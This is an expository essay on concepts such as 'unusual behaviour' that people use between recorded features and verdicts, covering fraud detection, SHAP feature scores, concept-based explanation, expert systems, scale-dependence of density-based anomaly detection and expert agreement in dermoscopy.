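# Intermediate concepts without a definition in the input features: how people use them and how machines can learn them

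## Features, outcomes and the concepts people put between them

An intermediate concept is an idea that a person uses to get from the recorded facts of a case to a verdict. A doctor reads a heart trace, calls the rhythm irregular and makes a diagnosis. A fraud analyst reads a list of card payments, calls the behaviour unusual and blocks the card. The record doesn't contain the words "irregular" or "unusual", and usually nobody has written down how to compute them from it. People can use these concepts without such a definition, but a computer program that has to learn the same judgement from past cases has a harder task, because it receives only the facts and the verdicts, not the concepts that connected them.

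In a bank's table of card payments, for example, each row is one payment. Most of the columns hold input features, which are the values the bank recorded at the time of the payment. The last column holds the outcome label, which the bank fills in later to show whether the customer disputed the payment.

| Card | Amount | Time | Place | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £23 | Monday 17:40 | Leeds | not fraud |
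| A | £41 | Thursday 18:05 | Leeds | not fraud |
| A | £890 | Saturday 03:12 | Lisbon | fraud |
| B | £12 | Saturday 12:30 | York | not fraud |

A learner is a procedure that takes many thousands of such rows and adjusts a formula until its output matches the last column as often as possible. The finished formula is the model. Given a new row with the last column empty, the model returns a number, say 0.62, which the bank reads as the probability of fraud. The formula may be a chain of yes-or-no tests (a decision tree) or a very long series of multiplications and additions (a neural network). The procedure does not require any step in the formula to correspond to something an analyst would recognise.

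Suppose an analyst sees the third row, blocks the card, and tells a colleague she did so because of "unusual behaviour". Her explanation is local because it accounts for this payment and perhaps for others much like it. A global explanation would account for how she decides in general. Most research on explanation in AI deals with explanations that machines give to people. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, instead examines what a learner could do with the explanations that people give.

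### Four kinds of human explanation

Dix and colleagues sort these explanations into four kinds. In a feature constraint, the person names a column that the decision must use. The constraint can be exact ("amount over £500"), loose ("amount is large") or without detail ("use the amount"). With importance measures, the person assigns weights to the columns. In the paper's medical example, a doctor gives a raised white blood cell count 0.8, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. Free text can contain constraints, weights and entirely new terms, and extracting them is a problem in itself.

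The other kind is what the paper calls intermediate features. These are terms such as "unusual behaviour" that people use in a decision but that "do not have an a priori definition or derivation from the features". "Intermediate concept" is a safer name because the term is not one of the columns. "A priori" means only that no derivation exists when the person uses the term, so somebody could possibly work one out afterwards.

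"Unusual behaviour" differs in practice from the other kinds because it does not refer to any column. Constraints and weights name columns, so it is clear where to put them. For example, a programmer can force a decision tree to test the amount before it classifies this payment. Even the vague "amount is large" refers to one column and one direction, so the learner only has to find the cut-off.

The paper's proposals for dealing with that are its least supported part. Dix and colleagues suggest either training a separate classifier for each new concept and adding its output to the table as another column, or "clamping", which means holding one unit inside a neural network at the person's supplied value during training. They ran no experiments on these or any of their other proposals, and they describe the algorithms as a starting point. Their planned next step is to work on constraints and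 weights in Query-by-Browsing, an older database tool of Dix's, and does not address undefined concepts. The paper is useful for its definition and for the question it raises, but any evidence has to come from other work.

### Heart rhythm and pallor

Some new terms from an expert are not intermediate concepts in this sense, because they bring in new data. Dix and colleagues contrast two terms a doctor might use, "irregular heart rhythm" and "gray pallor". The doctor derives an irregular heart rhythm from data that the machine also has, such as an ECG trace (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and can sometimes point to the stretch of trace that shows it. The doctor observes a gray pallor while examining the patient, but the machine has no record of the patient's skin, so the pallor should be treated as a new input feature.

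The trace already contains the information needed to recognise an irregular rhythm, so the learner only needs someone to mark which traces count as irregular. But it can't recover pallor from the existing columns unless something in them happens to correlate with it. Otherwise pallor needs a new column, and someone has to look at every future patient to fill it in.

In the bank, "unusual behaviour" is like the rhythm if the analyst reads it off the table, while "the customer sounded coached on the phone" is like the pallor. Real cases can be harder to sort. For *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) worked with fraud analysts to list the patterns they look for in an online retailer's payments. The list includes "Suspicious Customer", "High speed ordering" and, as a sign of a legitimate payment, "Good customer history". Balayan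 and colleagues note that such concepts may carry information that is not in the data. An analyst who ticks "Suspicious Customer" may have derived it from the columns, or may remember a tip-off from last week. The tick doesn't show which, and a learner that tries to reproduce it from the columns will succeed in the first case but have to guess in the second.

### What a list of feature scores leaves out

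Machine-generated explanations of decisions based on tabular data usually consist of feature scores, which measure how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports a typical set of scores, averaged over all the transactions its system flagged: 0.412 for the amount, 0.287 for the frequency of transactions, 0.198 for a change of location and 0.103 for the hour.

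These scores come from SHAP, a popular method that borrows from the theory of cooperative games. It treats the features as players who together produced the output, and shares the output out among them. A made-up case with two features shows how. Suppose the fraud model returns 0.02 for a typical payment. If only the amount changes, to £890, it returns 0.10. If only the hour changes, to three in the morning, it returns 0.04. With both changes it returns 0.62. SHAP now averages over the orders in which one could make the changes:

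- The amount adds 0.08 if it comes first (0.10 − 0.02) and 0.58 if it comes second (0.62 − 0.04), so its score is 0.33.
- The hour adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.52 if it comes second, so its score is 0.27.

The scores add up correctly, to the 0.60 by which this payment exceeds a typical one. But almost all of that rise, 0.50 of it, belongs to the combination, and the method has split it down the middle. A quite different model, in which a large amount always adds 0.33 and a late hour always adds 0.27, would produce exactly the same list. The analyst's objection was to a large payment in the middle of the night, and the list cannot tell her whether the model shares it. (Variants of the method that score pairs of features would expose the 0.50. They lengthen the list, and they still do not name what the pair amounts to.)

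Some patterns span several payments. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) study money laundering, where the telling sign is the path that funds take as someone scatters them over many accounts. They argue that scores on features cannot capture the intent behind such a sequence. They have an interest in saying this because they promote a rival method, but the point holds because a score for "amount" describes only the amount. If an engineer has built a column such as "change of location", part of the comparison with earlier payments can get a score, but only because a person has already done that part of the abstraction.

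The usefulness of feature scores may also depend on who reads them. Balayan and colleagues found lists of this kind "too specific and too technical" for fraud analysts, and Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance. But some users are satisfied with feature scores. In the banking paper, five professionals with experience in audit and compliance each reviewed the scores for 20 flagged transactions, and the benefit they singled out was that the scores gave them the wording they needed to draft audit findings. Five people is a small sample, but an auditor who has to justify a flag in writing may well want the columns named, so I would not extend the fraud analysts' complaints to every use of feature scores.

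### Explaining in concepts instead

Like feature attribution, concept-based explanation aims to say what a prediction depended on, but it uses human concepts instead of input features. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) distinguish the space a model works in, *E*ₘ, with dimensions such as pixel values and the network's internal activity, from the space people think in, *E*ₕ, whose dimensions are concepts. They describe interpreting the model as finding a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ, and they expect any such function to be imperfect and to miss some human concepts. Their method produces one number per concept, such as how strongly a prediction of "zebra" responds to stripes.

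Users can specify a concept by supplying examples, which is attractive when the concept is undefined. To ask about "curly", a user collects pictures of curly hair and curly textures, without having to define curliness in pixels. A bank could in principle do the same with payments that its analysts have called unusual.

It is less clear how well the approach carries over to other kinds of data, because it was developed around images. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that researchers in the field do not agree on what a concept is. They most often use the word for any notion that ordinary language can describe, such as "fluffy ear". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) lists desirable properties of a concept instead of defining the term. An example of a concept should mean something on its own, and different people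 should find a similar meaning in it. Examples of one concept should look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter to the prediction. Stripes easily meet these criteria, but examples of "unusual behaviour" may not resemble each other. An £890 payment in Lisbon at night and forty £1 payments within an hour are both unusual, but they have almost nothing else in common.

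Karolczak and Stefanowski say that research on tabular data has neglected concepts and relied on feature scores. They propose representing a concept as a region bounded in a few related columns, which would at least put the large amount and the late hour back together. They also say that nobody has yet made the extraction of such regions work on tables. Even with images, it remains difficult to show that a concept caused a prediction and was not merely present. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026), earlier methods either fail to establish that causal link or establish it for only one concept at a time.

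### Expert systems and the concepts of experts

Expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules taken from human specialists, already used concepts between data and verdict. *Heuristic Classification* (Clancey, 1985) found the same pattern in a dozen of them. The program abstracts the data, jumps from the abstraction to a broad class of solutions, then narrows the class. In MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections, one chain starts from a white blood cell count below 2,500. The program classifies that count as low, a low count as leukopenia (a shortage of white cells), a patient with leukopenia as immunosuppressed, and an immunosuppressed patient as a "compromised host". It then jumps to infection by a gram-negative bacterium, which is a large class, and narrows it to *E. coli*.

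"Compromised host" is an intermediate concept with a definition. Engineers had written down every step leading to it, and the program treated those steps as certain. Only the step from the concept to a class of infection was a rule of thumb. Other systems linked features to concepts less strictly. GRUNDY, a program that recommended books, relied on a hand-written link to infer that a reader who watched no television was educated, although, as Clancey observes, watching no television is neither necessary nor sufficient for being educated.

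Knowledge elicitation, the work of getting experts to state such links, turned out to be slow. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) reports that one working rule per person per day counted as adequate progress, because explaining a judgment is a separate skill from making it. A chemical company hires a spectroscopist to interpret spectra, and the spectroscopist may never have needed to explain how. Experts can, however, judge examples.

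Shapiro's method, structured induction, relies on that. The expert breaks the problem into named sub-questions and breaks those down again until a programmer can code each of the lowest items directly. Then, working from the bottom up, the expert supplies example cases with answers for each sub-question, and a learning program called ID3 builds a decision tree from them. The expert tries the tree on further cases and corrects it until satisfied. The finished tree serves as a single attribute one level up.

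The harder of the two test problems was a chess ending with 209,718 legal positions, king and rook against king and a pawn one step from promotion. The program had to determine whether White wins with White to move. The input features are, in effect, the squares on which the pieces stand. *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* (Gaines, 1995) describes the positions of the pieces as well defined, unlike the attributes a chess expert uses to assess them. For example, one of Shapiro's sub-questions was whether Black has a "good delayed skewer threat". Strong players understand this phrase, but no one had defined it in terms of squares until Shapiro's work produced a definition in the form of a tree.

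An early version, which Shapiro's team built before consulting specialists in the ending, was wrong on about 1 per cent of the legal positions. A later rule, built from 325 examples that experts supplied, was wrong on only fifteen positions. After repairs the rule was correct on every legal position, and 61 examples were enough to rebuild it. Without the sub-questions, ID3 needed 175 examples and produced a tree that people could not follow. When Shapiro gave ID3 the 61 examples without the sub-questions, the resulting trees supplied on average only 0.151 of the 0.959 bits of information needed to settle whether a position is won. By that measure the expert's structure accounted for about 84 per cent of the information in the rule, though Shapiro concedes that part of the loss may be due to ID3, which copes less well with many attributes at once.

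Twelve years later Gaines showed that the intermediate layer was less necessary than this suggests. A newer learner, given all 3,196 combinations of Shapiro's lowest-level attributes and no sub-questions, found a compact rule much like the experts' own. Gaines did not conclude that the expert was superfluous, because the attributes had come from chess players and already reflected much of how they see the board. Shapiro could also check the final verdict on every legal position by exhaustive computation, whereas a bank has only the payments that occurred, with labels that depend on which customers complained.

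## Why the features do not settle what counts as unusual

An analyst who calls a payment unusual is comparing it with other payments. The bank's table contains those payments, but it does not determine which of them to compare, how far back to go, or what scale to use for measuring differences. It also does not determine whether "unusual" means that something rarely happens or that it should not happen. The analyst makes these choices each time she uses the word, usually without noticing, and a colleague with the same table can choose differently without making a mistake.

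Payment law leaves the same gap. In the EU and the UK, a customer who pays online normally has to prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone. Under Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, a payment provider may skip that step for a low-risk payment if its risk analysis has found no "abnormal spending or behavioural pattern of the payer". The article gives no formula for an abnormal pattern. Asked about it, the European Banking Authority wrote that the provider identifies such patterns itself, with its own risk-analysis tool.

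### Compared with whom, and over what period

The reference class is the set of cases someone compares a case with to judge whether it is unusual. For a card payment, the obvious candidates are the customer's own payments, those of similar customers, and those of all customers. The regulation requires providers to consider both the individual's past spending and the payment histories of all their users, and to combine these with other factors in one risk score, but it does not specify the weights.

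Whether a payment is unusual can easily depend on which payments it is compared with. Suppose half of a bank's payments come from students and half from builders. One in 1,000 student payments is above 1,000 euros, compared with one in five builder payments. About one in ten of all the bank's payments is then above 1,000 euros, so a student's payment of 1,900 euros looks ordinary among all payments but very rare among student payments.

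Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, fault most anomaly detectors for learning a single distribution of normal cases. That distribution, *p*(*x*), averages the distributions *p*(*x* | *c*) for each context *c*. They want detectors to judge a case by *p*(*x* | *c*), so that whether it counts as abnormal depends on both the observation and its context. They add that different divisions into contexts can produce the same overall distribution, so we cannot tell from the data which division to use. Someone has to decide to group customers into students and builders rather than into those under and over forty.

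The choice of comparison class can change most of the flags. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) tested a detector of odd ship movements with one threshold for all vessels and with a separate threshold for each context, such as sailing in a straight line. Out of about 108,000 cases, the single threshold flagged 234 and the separate thresholds flagged 292, but only 156 cases were on both lists. These counts don't measure which list was better. A narrower class may seem fairer to the customer, but it contains fewer payments to compare with. For example, this customer's payments from Lisbon at three in the morning may include only the payment in question.

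Explanations of a model's output depend on the same choice. SHAP, the method behind the feature scores in the previous section, needs a background set of cases for comparison. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, note that image researchers often use an all-black picture as the background, but that fraud detection has no such universal reference point. They explained one transaction first against normal transactions only and then against frauds only. The explanations changed fairly little for simple models such as logistic regression, but changed more for random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks.

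Two decisions by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, show people making these choices. In November 2018 a customer, Mr D, went into a Metro Bank branch and transferred £9,550 to a scammer for a camper van he had never seen. The bank argued that the transfer was not suspicious and that people often have good reason to pay for a vehicle. The ombudsman compared the transfer with Mr D's own account. The year before, he had made card payments of over £1,000 to a holiday resort and another large payment to a motorcycle retailer. Between February and July 2018 he had made no payments, and afterwards only a few. On that basis the ombudsman found the transfer "unusual and out of character" and concluded that the bank should refund it. The further back the ombudsman had looked, the more weight the large purchases would have had relative to the quiet months.

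In *DRN-5309689*, a 2025 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, a Bank of Scotland customer had paid £2,500 to a supposed investment firm. The ombudsman compared the payment with the customer's statements for the preceding months, but she also remarked that customers quite commonly pay up to that amount, which adds customers in general as a second reference class. She found that the payment was not unusual enough for the bank to step in, although she thought the firm was most likely running a scam.

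### The scale of measurement

Even with the reference class and the window fixed, the scale can decide which payment looks odd. Suppose a customer's past payments are 10, 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 euros, and two new ones arrive, of 1 euro and 1,900 euros. A common way to score a new payment is to divide its distance from the mean of the past payments by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that mean. The score can use the amounts themselves or their logarithms, which count factors of ten (10 becomes 1, 100 becomes 2, and 1,000 becomes 3).

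| Scale | Mean of past payments | Standard deviation | Score of 1 euro | Score of 1,900 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 424 | 471 | −0.90 | 3.13 |
| Logarithm of euros | 2 | 0.89 | −2.24 | 1.43 |

The euro scale measures differences, so the payment of 1,900 is the unusual one: it is 900 more than any past payment, while 1 is only 9 less than the smallest. The logarithmic scale measures ratios, so the payment of 1 is the unusual one, because it is a tenth of the smallest past payment, while 1,900 is less than twice the largest. An analyst worried about the size of the loss has a reason to use the euro scale, and one looking for a thief who tests a stolen card with tiny payments has a reason to use the logarithmic scale.

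The choice of window also affects the score. If the two payments of 1,000 euros are the oldest and the analyst looks only at the last three (100, 10 and 10), the mean falls to 40 and the standard deviation to about 42. The payment of 1,900 euros then scores nearly 44. If the earlier payments came in the opposite order, it would score 2.83 against the last three.

An engineer often picks the scale before any analyst sees the data. In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) built a fraud-detection system for a financial institution. They made it plot each card on logarithmic axes because they expected very skewed distributions. A person then draws an ellipse around the cards that look out of place. On linear axes, a few very busy cards would stretch the plot and squeeze the others into a corner, so the same person would probably circle different cards.

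### Why a perfect model of the data does not help

More data and a less crude summary than the mean and standard deviation of five payments would not remove the conflict. A bank with millions of payments could estimate the full probability density, which measures how concentrated payments are around each amount, and call payments unusual where the density is lowest. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that the conflict remains even if the estimate is exact.

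The reason is that density is probability per unit of measurement. On the first scale the unit is a euro, and on the second it is a unit of logarithm, and these do not line up. The step from 1 euro to 2 covers 0.30 units of logarithm, but the step from 1,900 to 1,901 covers only 0.0002. Logarithms therefore spread small payments out and pack large ones together. For a reversible change from *x* to *z* = *f*(*x*), the rule in one dimension is:

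density at *z* = density at *x* ÷ |*f*′(*x*)|

For the base-10 logarithm, *f*′(*x*) is 1/(2.303*x*), so switching to the logarithmic scale multiplies the density at each amount by 2.303 times that amount. The multiplier for a payment of 1,900 euros is therefore 1,900 times the multiplier for a payment of 1 euro. If payments of 1 euro are 100 times as dense as payments of 1,900 euros on the euro scale, payments of 1,900 euros are 19 times as dense as payments of 1 euro on the logarithmic scale. Both descriptions are exact, but they rank the two payments by density in opposite orders.

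Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, given unlimited data, a reversible change of representation should not affect which cases are outliers, because it neither adds nor removes information. Density violates this principle. For any continuous score *s*(*x*) that always stays above some positive number, they show how to construct a reversible representation in which the density at every point equals that score. In one dimension, the new coordinate has to grow at the rate *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*), where *p* is the old density, and dividing *p* by that rate leaves *s*. For example, replacing each payment amount by its percentile spreads the payments evenly between 0 and 100, so every payment has the same density and none stands out. With two or more features, a reversible change can even swap the densities of two chosen cases while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

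These constructions are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely distort their input features on purpose. But they also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. They generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with about one in a thousand white and about one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A viewer would see the white pixels as the outliers, but a density test picks out only the dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice. The test misses the white pixels because they all lie within a tiny range of colours, while the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times as large, so the two have the same density.

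Payments come in whole cents, so strictly they have probabilities rather than densities, and relabelling the amounts doesn't change those probabilities. But someone still has to decide which amounts or kinds of shop count as the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns how frequent each dog breed is. Such a model can rate any dog as 100 times more out of place than any cat, although dogs as a whole are common. In the same way, restaurant payments would look rare at a bank that records forty kinds of restaurant and one kind of supermarket.

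Le Lan and Dinh prefer to divide the density of normal cases by a second density, which describes how anomalies are likely to fall. A change of scale alters both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as a main advantage of ratios in particle physics. The method requires a guess about what anomalies look like, but so does ranking by density alone. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this ranking is the best possible method if anomalies fall evenly over the chosen space. For payments of up to 2,000 euros, "evenly" on the euro scale means that 95 per cent of frauds are above 100 euros. On the logarithmic scale, it means that a fraud is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 euros as between 100 and 1,000. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming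 how fraud amounts are distributed, which past normal payments can't confirm.

The problem may be less common in ordinary tables than the theorem suggests. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ranked cases by estimated density on 47 tabular datasets. On average, a normal case got a higher density than an anomaly about 86 per cent of the time, which beat all 13 rival detectors. They count a dataset as a failure only if most rivals do clearly better, so a dataset on which nearly every method does poorly does not count. They also used the columns much as the datasets supplied them, apart from a simple rescaling that cannot change the order of the densities. Their result is good evidence that the columns people choose to record often suit the anomalies people care about, but a bank cannot learn from it whether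 its own analysts think in euros or in ratios.

### Rare or improper

So far "unusual" has meant "rare", but an analyst may also mean that nobody ought to be spending money in this way. Spending can be unusual in one sense but not the other. The £2,500 investment payment was unremarkable, though it was probably part of a scam. Conversely, Cordeiro and colleagues found three strange patterns in their card data, and not all were confirmed as fraud. In one, a card made 66 payments in a day, mostly of $0.99 to one small merchant, about three minutes apart. Each payment was ordinary, and the institution had taken them for honest until their regularity drew attention and its experts confirmed fraud. In another, a group of cards also paid at suspiciously regular intervals, but the experts did not confirm fraud.

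The US rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) uses both meanings of "unusual". A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the transaction "has no business or apparent lawful purpose" or is not the sort this customer would normally make. In either case, the bank must report it only if it knows of no reasonable explanation.

People seem to blend the two meanings without being told to. In *Normality* (2016), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. About a third estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. For hours of television per day, the mean answer was 4.00 for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal in this case, as it did for 14 of the 20 quantities overall.

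The average alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in "normal" across the quantities, and adding the ideal raised this to 96 per cent. Bear and Knobe had picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. People also did not blend the two by a fixed formula. They thought it ideal to read 26 books a year, but put the normal number at 9.9, slightly below their estimate of the average. Bear and Knobe repeated the study with more people, found three of the six exceptions again, and concluded that some further factor must play a part.

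A later experiment in the series tested whether the ideal causes the shift. Participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each tool worked. Bear and Knobe varied the average length and the best length separately, then asked people to adjust a slider until the tool looked normal or, in a control group, average. The length people chose as normal rose with both the average and the best length. In the control group, the chosen length fell slightly as the best length rose, so people had not just misremembered the average. The two factors together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in the answers, which leaves a lot to individual judgment.

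In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) goes further and argues that people generally make sense of the world with this value-laden notion instead of a purely statistical one. The participants in the 2016 experiments were not judging fraud, and trained analysts may separate the statistical and value-laden meanings more clearly. But if an analyst uses "unusual" the way other people use "not normal", her judgment depends partly on a standard of proper spending, which a list of past amounts does not contain.

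### Three ways to lack a definition

The phrase "without a definition in the features" can therefore describe different situations. In the simplest, a function of the features defines the concept, but nobody has written it down. Shapiro's "good delayed skewer threat" was like this until the chess experts' examples produced a tree for it. "Unusual" would be like this for an analyst who, without knowing it, always reacted to payments whose logarithm was more than three standard deviations from the mean logarithm of the customer's last 90 days of payments. A programmer who guessed the rule could code it in minutes.

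In other cases the concept depends on something that nobody recorded. If two cases have identical features and the concept applies to only one of them, no function of the features computes the concept, because a function always returns the same answer for the same input. Suppose two customers have identical accounts and make identical transfers of £9,550 for a camper van. One has driven the van and the other, like Mr D, has never seen it. If "suspicious" applies only to the second transfer, a larger model or more rows of the same table will not help, but asking the customers at the counter whether they have seen the van would. Wilkinghoff and colleagues give a similar example of a museum's night camera, where the same image of a person in a gallery is normal if the person is a guard on patrol and anomalous if it is a stranger.

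A model can still learn how often the concept applies to cases with the same features. If it applies to 30 of every 100, the best yes-or-no answer is "no", which is wrong for those 30, and the best probability estimate is 0.3.

For this test, "features" must mean everything the learner receives. Two identical rows can belong to customers with very different histories, and if the learner also sees those histories, the cases are not identical. The absence of a conflicting pair proves little, because with amounts recorded to the penny and times to the minute, two cases will hardly ever match exactly. In practice, detecting unrecorded information therefore requires statistical tests.

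The word "truly" also matters, because people may differ about the concept or change their minds. Two analysts can label identical cases differently because one compares each payment with the customer's own past payments and the other compares it with everyone's. Then there is no single function to find, though there may be one for each analyst. A column recording who made each judgment would let a learner separate them, and a date column might separate one analyst's old standards from her new ones. Researchers can measure how often annotators disagree, but the rate alone doesn't show why. Giving both analysts everything that either of them knew can help show why. If one had heard the customer on the phone and the other changes her mind after learning what was said, the table lacked a feature. If they still disagree, they mean different things by "unusual", and the bank has to decide whose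 meaning the model should learn.

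## How people state such concepts, and how a definition can be drawn out of them

If we ask an analyst why she blocked the payment, her answer will usually help us understand what she means by "unusual", but it will rarely define the word. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) sorts the explanations that language researchers collect from people into three kinds. A proximal mechanism is a partial account of how the facts lead to the verdict, such as "this customer shops in Leeds after work, so somebody else probably has the card in Lisbon". Evidence is the part of the input that mattered, such as the amount and the hour, without an account of how it led to the verdict. A procedure is a set of steps that someone else can follow, such as "block any payment over £500 between midnight and five".

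Only the procedure is ready for a programmer to code. In one of Tan's examples, the procedure for deciding whether a text presents two people as married is to check for the words "and his wife" between their names. But Tan points out that psychologists don't count procedures as explanations, because a person can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. The analyst's procedure would also block the card of a customer who works nights, without indicating why that might be a mistake.

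"Unusual behaviour" normally appears in a proximal mechanism, which people always leave incomplete. To explain why a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, Tan writes that "it" refers to the album and that "on July 1, 1997" gives the release date. This explanation doesn't define a year or state any rule of logic, because a human reader can supply both. A learner that has only the columns of a table can't fill such gaps.

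The analyst may also be unable to do better. Like Shapiro, Tan points out that people who can make a judgment can't always explain it, and adds that their reports of their own reasoning can be very inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for example, people have used legitimate facts about candidates to justify preferences that rested on race. Even a correct judgment can come with a bad explanation. One annotator had to explain why "several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching" implies that the bikers are on a stone road, and wrote that the spectators implied a bike competition.

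The wording of the question matters too. "Why" is very open, so researchers usually ask something narrower. In studies of whether a text is positive or negative, one team asked for the most important words in a film review that would tell someone to see the film. Another team, using different texts, asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. Tan's paper is a review and doesn't measure how much such differences change the answers, or how often explanations are wrong. Still, it gives good grounds for not treating an analyst's stated reason as a second set of correct labels.

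### Marking what mattered

Evidence is the easiest kind of answer for software to accept, because the person only has to point to it. Query-by-Browsing, the database tool that Dix and colleagues planned to extend, has allowed this since March 2025. The user ticks some rows of a table as wanted and others as unwanted, and the program infers a query that separates them, using a variant of ID3, the tree-building program from Shapiro's chess work. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes the new version, in which the user can also mark a column as important or to be ignored, and a cell as important or unimportant.

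The program drops ignored columns. To choose the next test for the tree, it scores each column by how well it separates the wanted rows from the others, and multiplies the score of an important column by a fixed factor. The effect of marking a cell depends on the proportion of marked cells among the rows that reach a point in the tree. One marked cell among a hundred rows hardly affects the first test, but it counts for much more further down, where its row may share a branch with only three others. In Dix's example, the program had used the name "Tom" in a query, and it found a query without the name after the user marked that cell as unimportant. Dix warns that the program can't always follow such preferences.

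Every mark refers to a column that already exists. The program can compare two columns, as in "outgoings > income", but a user who selected a row because of "unusual behaviour" cannot enter that phrase. She can mark the amount and the hour to show which columns she looked at, but she cannot record what she concluded from them.

### How steadily experts apply a concept

It is worth checking whether experts apply a concept consistently before trying to define it. Dermatologists have measured this for a concept similar to "unusual behaviour". Many moles show a mesh of brown lines, called a pigment network, under a dermoscope (a lighted skin magnifier). An "atypical" network is a warning sign of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines it partly by "increased variability in the color, thickness, and spacing of the lines", but gives no threshold for what counts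 as increased.

Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, had 40 experienced dermoscopists judge images of 108 lesions over the internet. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For "atypical pigment network" it was 0.45. If two doctors each called half of the lesions atypical, they would agree on half of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean they agreed on 72.5 per cent of them.

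The experts also judged 20 of the lesions a second time. Agreement with their own earlier answers was higher, at 0.63, but it ranged from 0.09 for one expert to 1.00 for another. A rule that perfectly reproduced an expert's first set of answers could therefore do badly on the second set.

Even so, the experts saw an atypical network in 77 per cent of their readings of melanomas and in 27 per cent of their readings of other lesions. It had the strongest association with melanoma of any item on the seven-point checklist they used. A concept can carry a lot of information about the outcome even if experts apply it inconsistently, so low agreement isn't a good enough reason to drop it.

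Agreement was lower in a more mixed group. In *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) analysed judgements of 477 lesions by 130 volunteers, just over half of them dermatologists. Agreement on "atypical network" was 0.21, on a different scale that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The lesions and the measure differ from those of 2003, so the drop can't be attributed to experience alone.

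Experts can disagree about whether a feature is present even in images chosen as clear examples of it. For *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024) asked leading experts to submit model examples of 31 features, then showed each image to five expert readers. On the examples of an atypical network, agreement was 70 per cent. Corrected for chance, it was −0.06 by kappa but 0.58 by Gwet's AC. Both values fit readers who saw the feature in about 83 per cent of their readings. At that rate, the chance agreement used in kappa is 72 per cent, slightly above the observed 70 per cent, while the one used in Gwet's AC is only 28 per cent. Gwet's AC is the fairer measure here because the images were picked to show the feature.

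When Liopyris and colleagues merged the four kinds of network into one category, agreement rose to 100 per cent. The readers all saw a network but differed over what kind it was. They had also marked where they saw each feature on the image. The researchers found 92 pairs of markings in which an area one reader called "atypical" overlapped heavily with an area another called "typical". Similarly, two fraud analysts might agree that a payment was large and late but disagree about whether that made it unusual.

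Merging categories also makes it easier to replace experts. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* reports good to excellent agreement between experts and an untrained crowd on these broader categories. It also notes that the definitions of such features may change over time, in which case old and new labels may not mean the same thing.

### Concepts that change during the work

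People may revise a concept within a single sitting, after seeing cases it handles badly. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 14 university students wrote decision rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They could change their rules after seeing real cases with the correct answers, and most did so repeatedly. One student realised only after seeing the cases that he had left out a house's age and living area. Another gave up her rules after four rounds and started a different set.

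The students found thresholds particularly hard to choose, and this was among the things they most often wanted help with. One expected age to matter for income but had no idea where to put the cut-off. Yet most preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate rule they were given, and one said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". Chen and colleagues then built a tool that adjusts the user's thresholds and, if asked, rearranges the rule. In a study with 43 people, those who had this help made fewer edits and took less time than those who edited by hand.

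The students weren't experts with settled concepts, so some of this revision probably came from learning about houses and hearts. An experienced analyst might change her mind less, but she would still have the problem of choosing a cut-off, because she can use "unusual" every day without ever picking a number.

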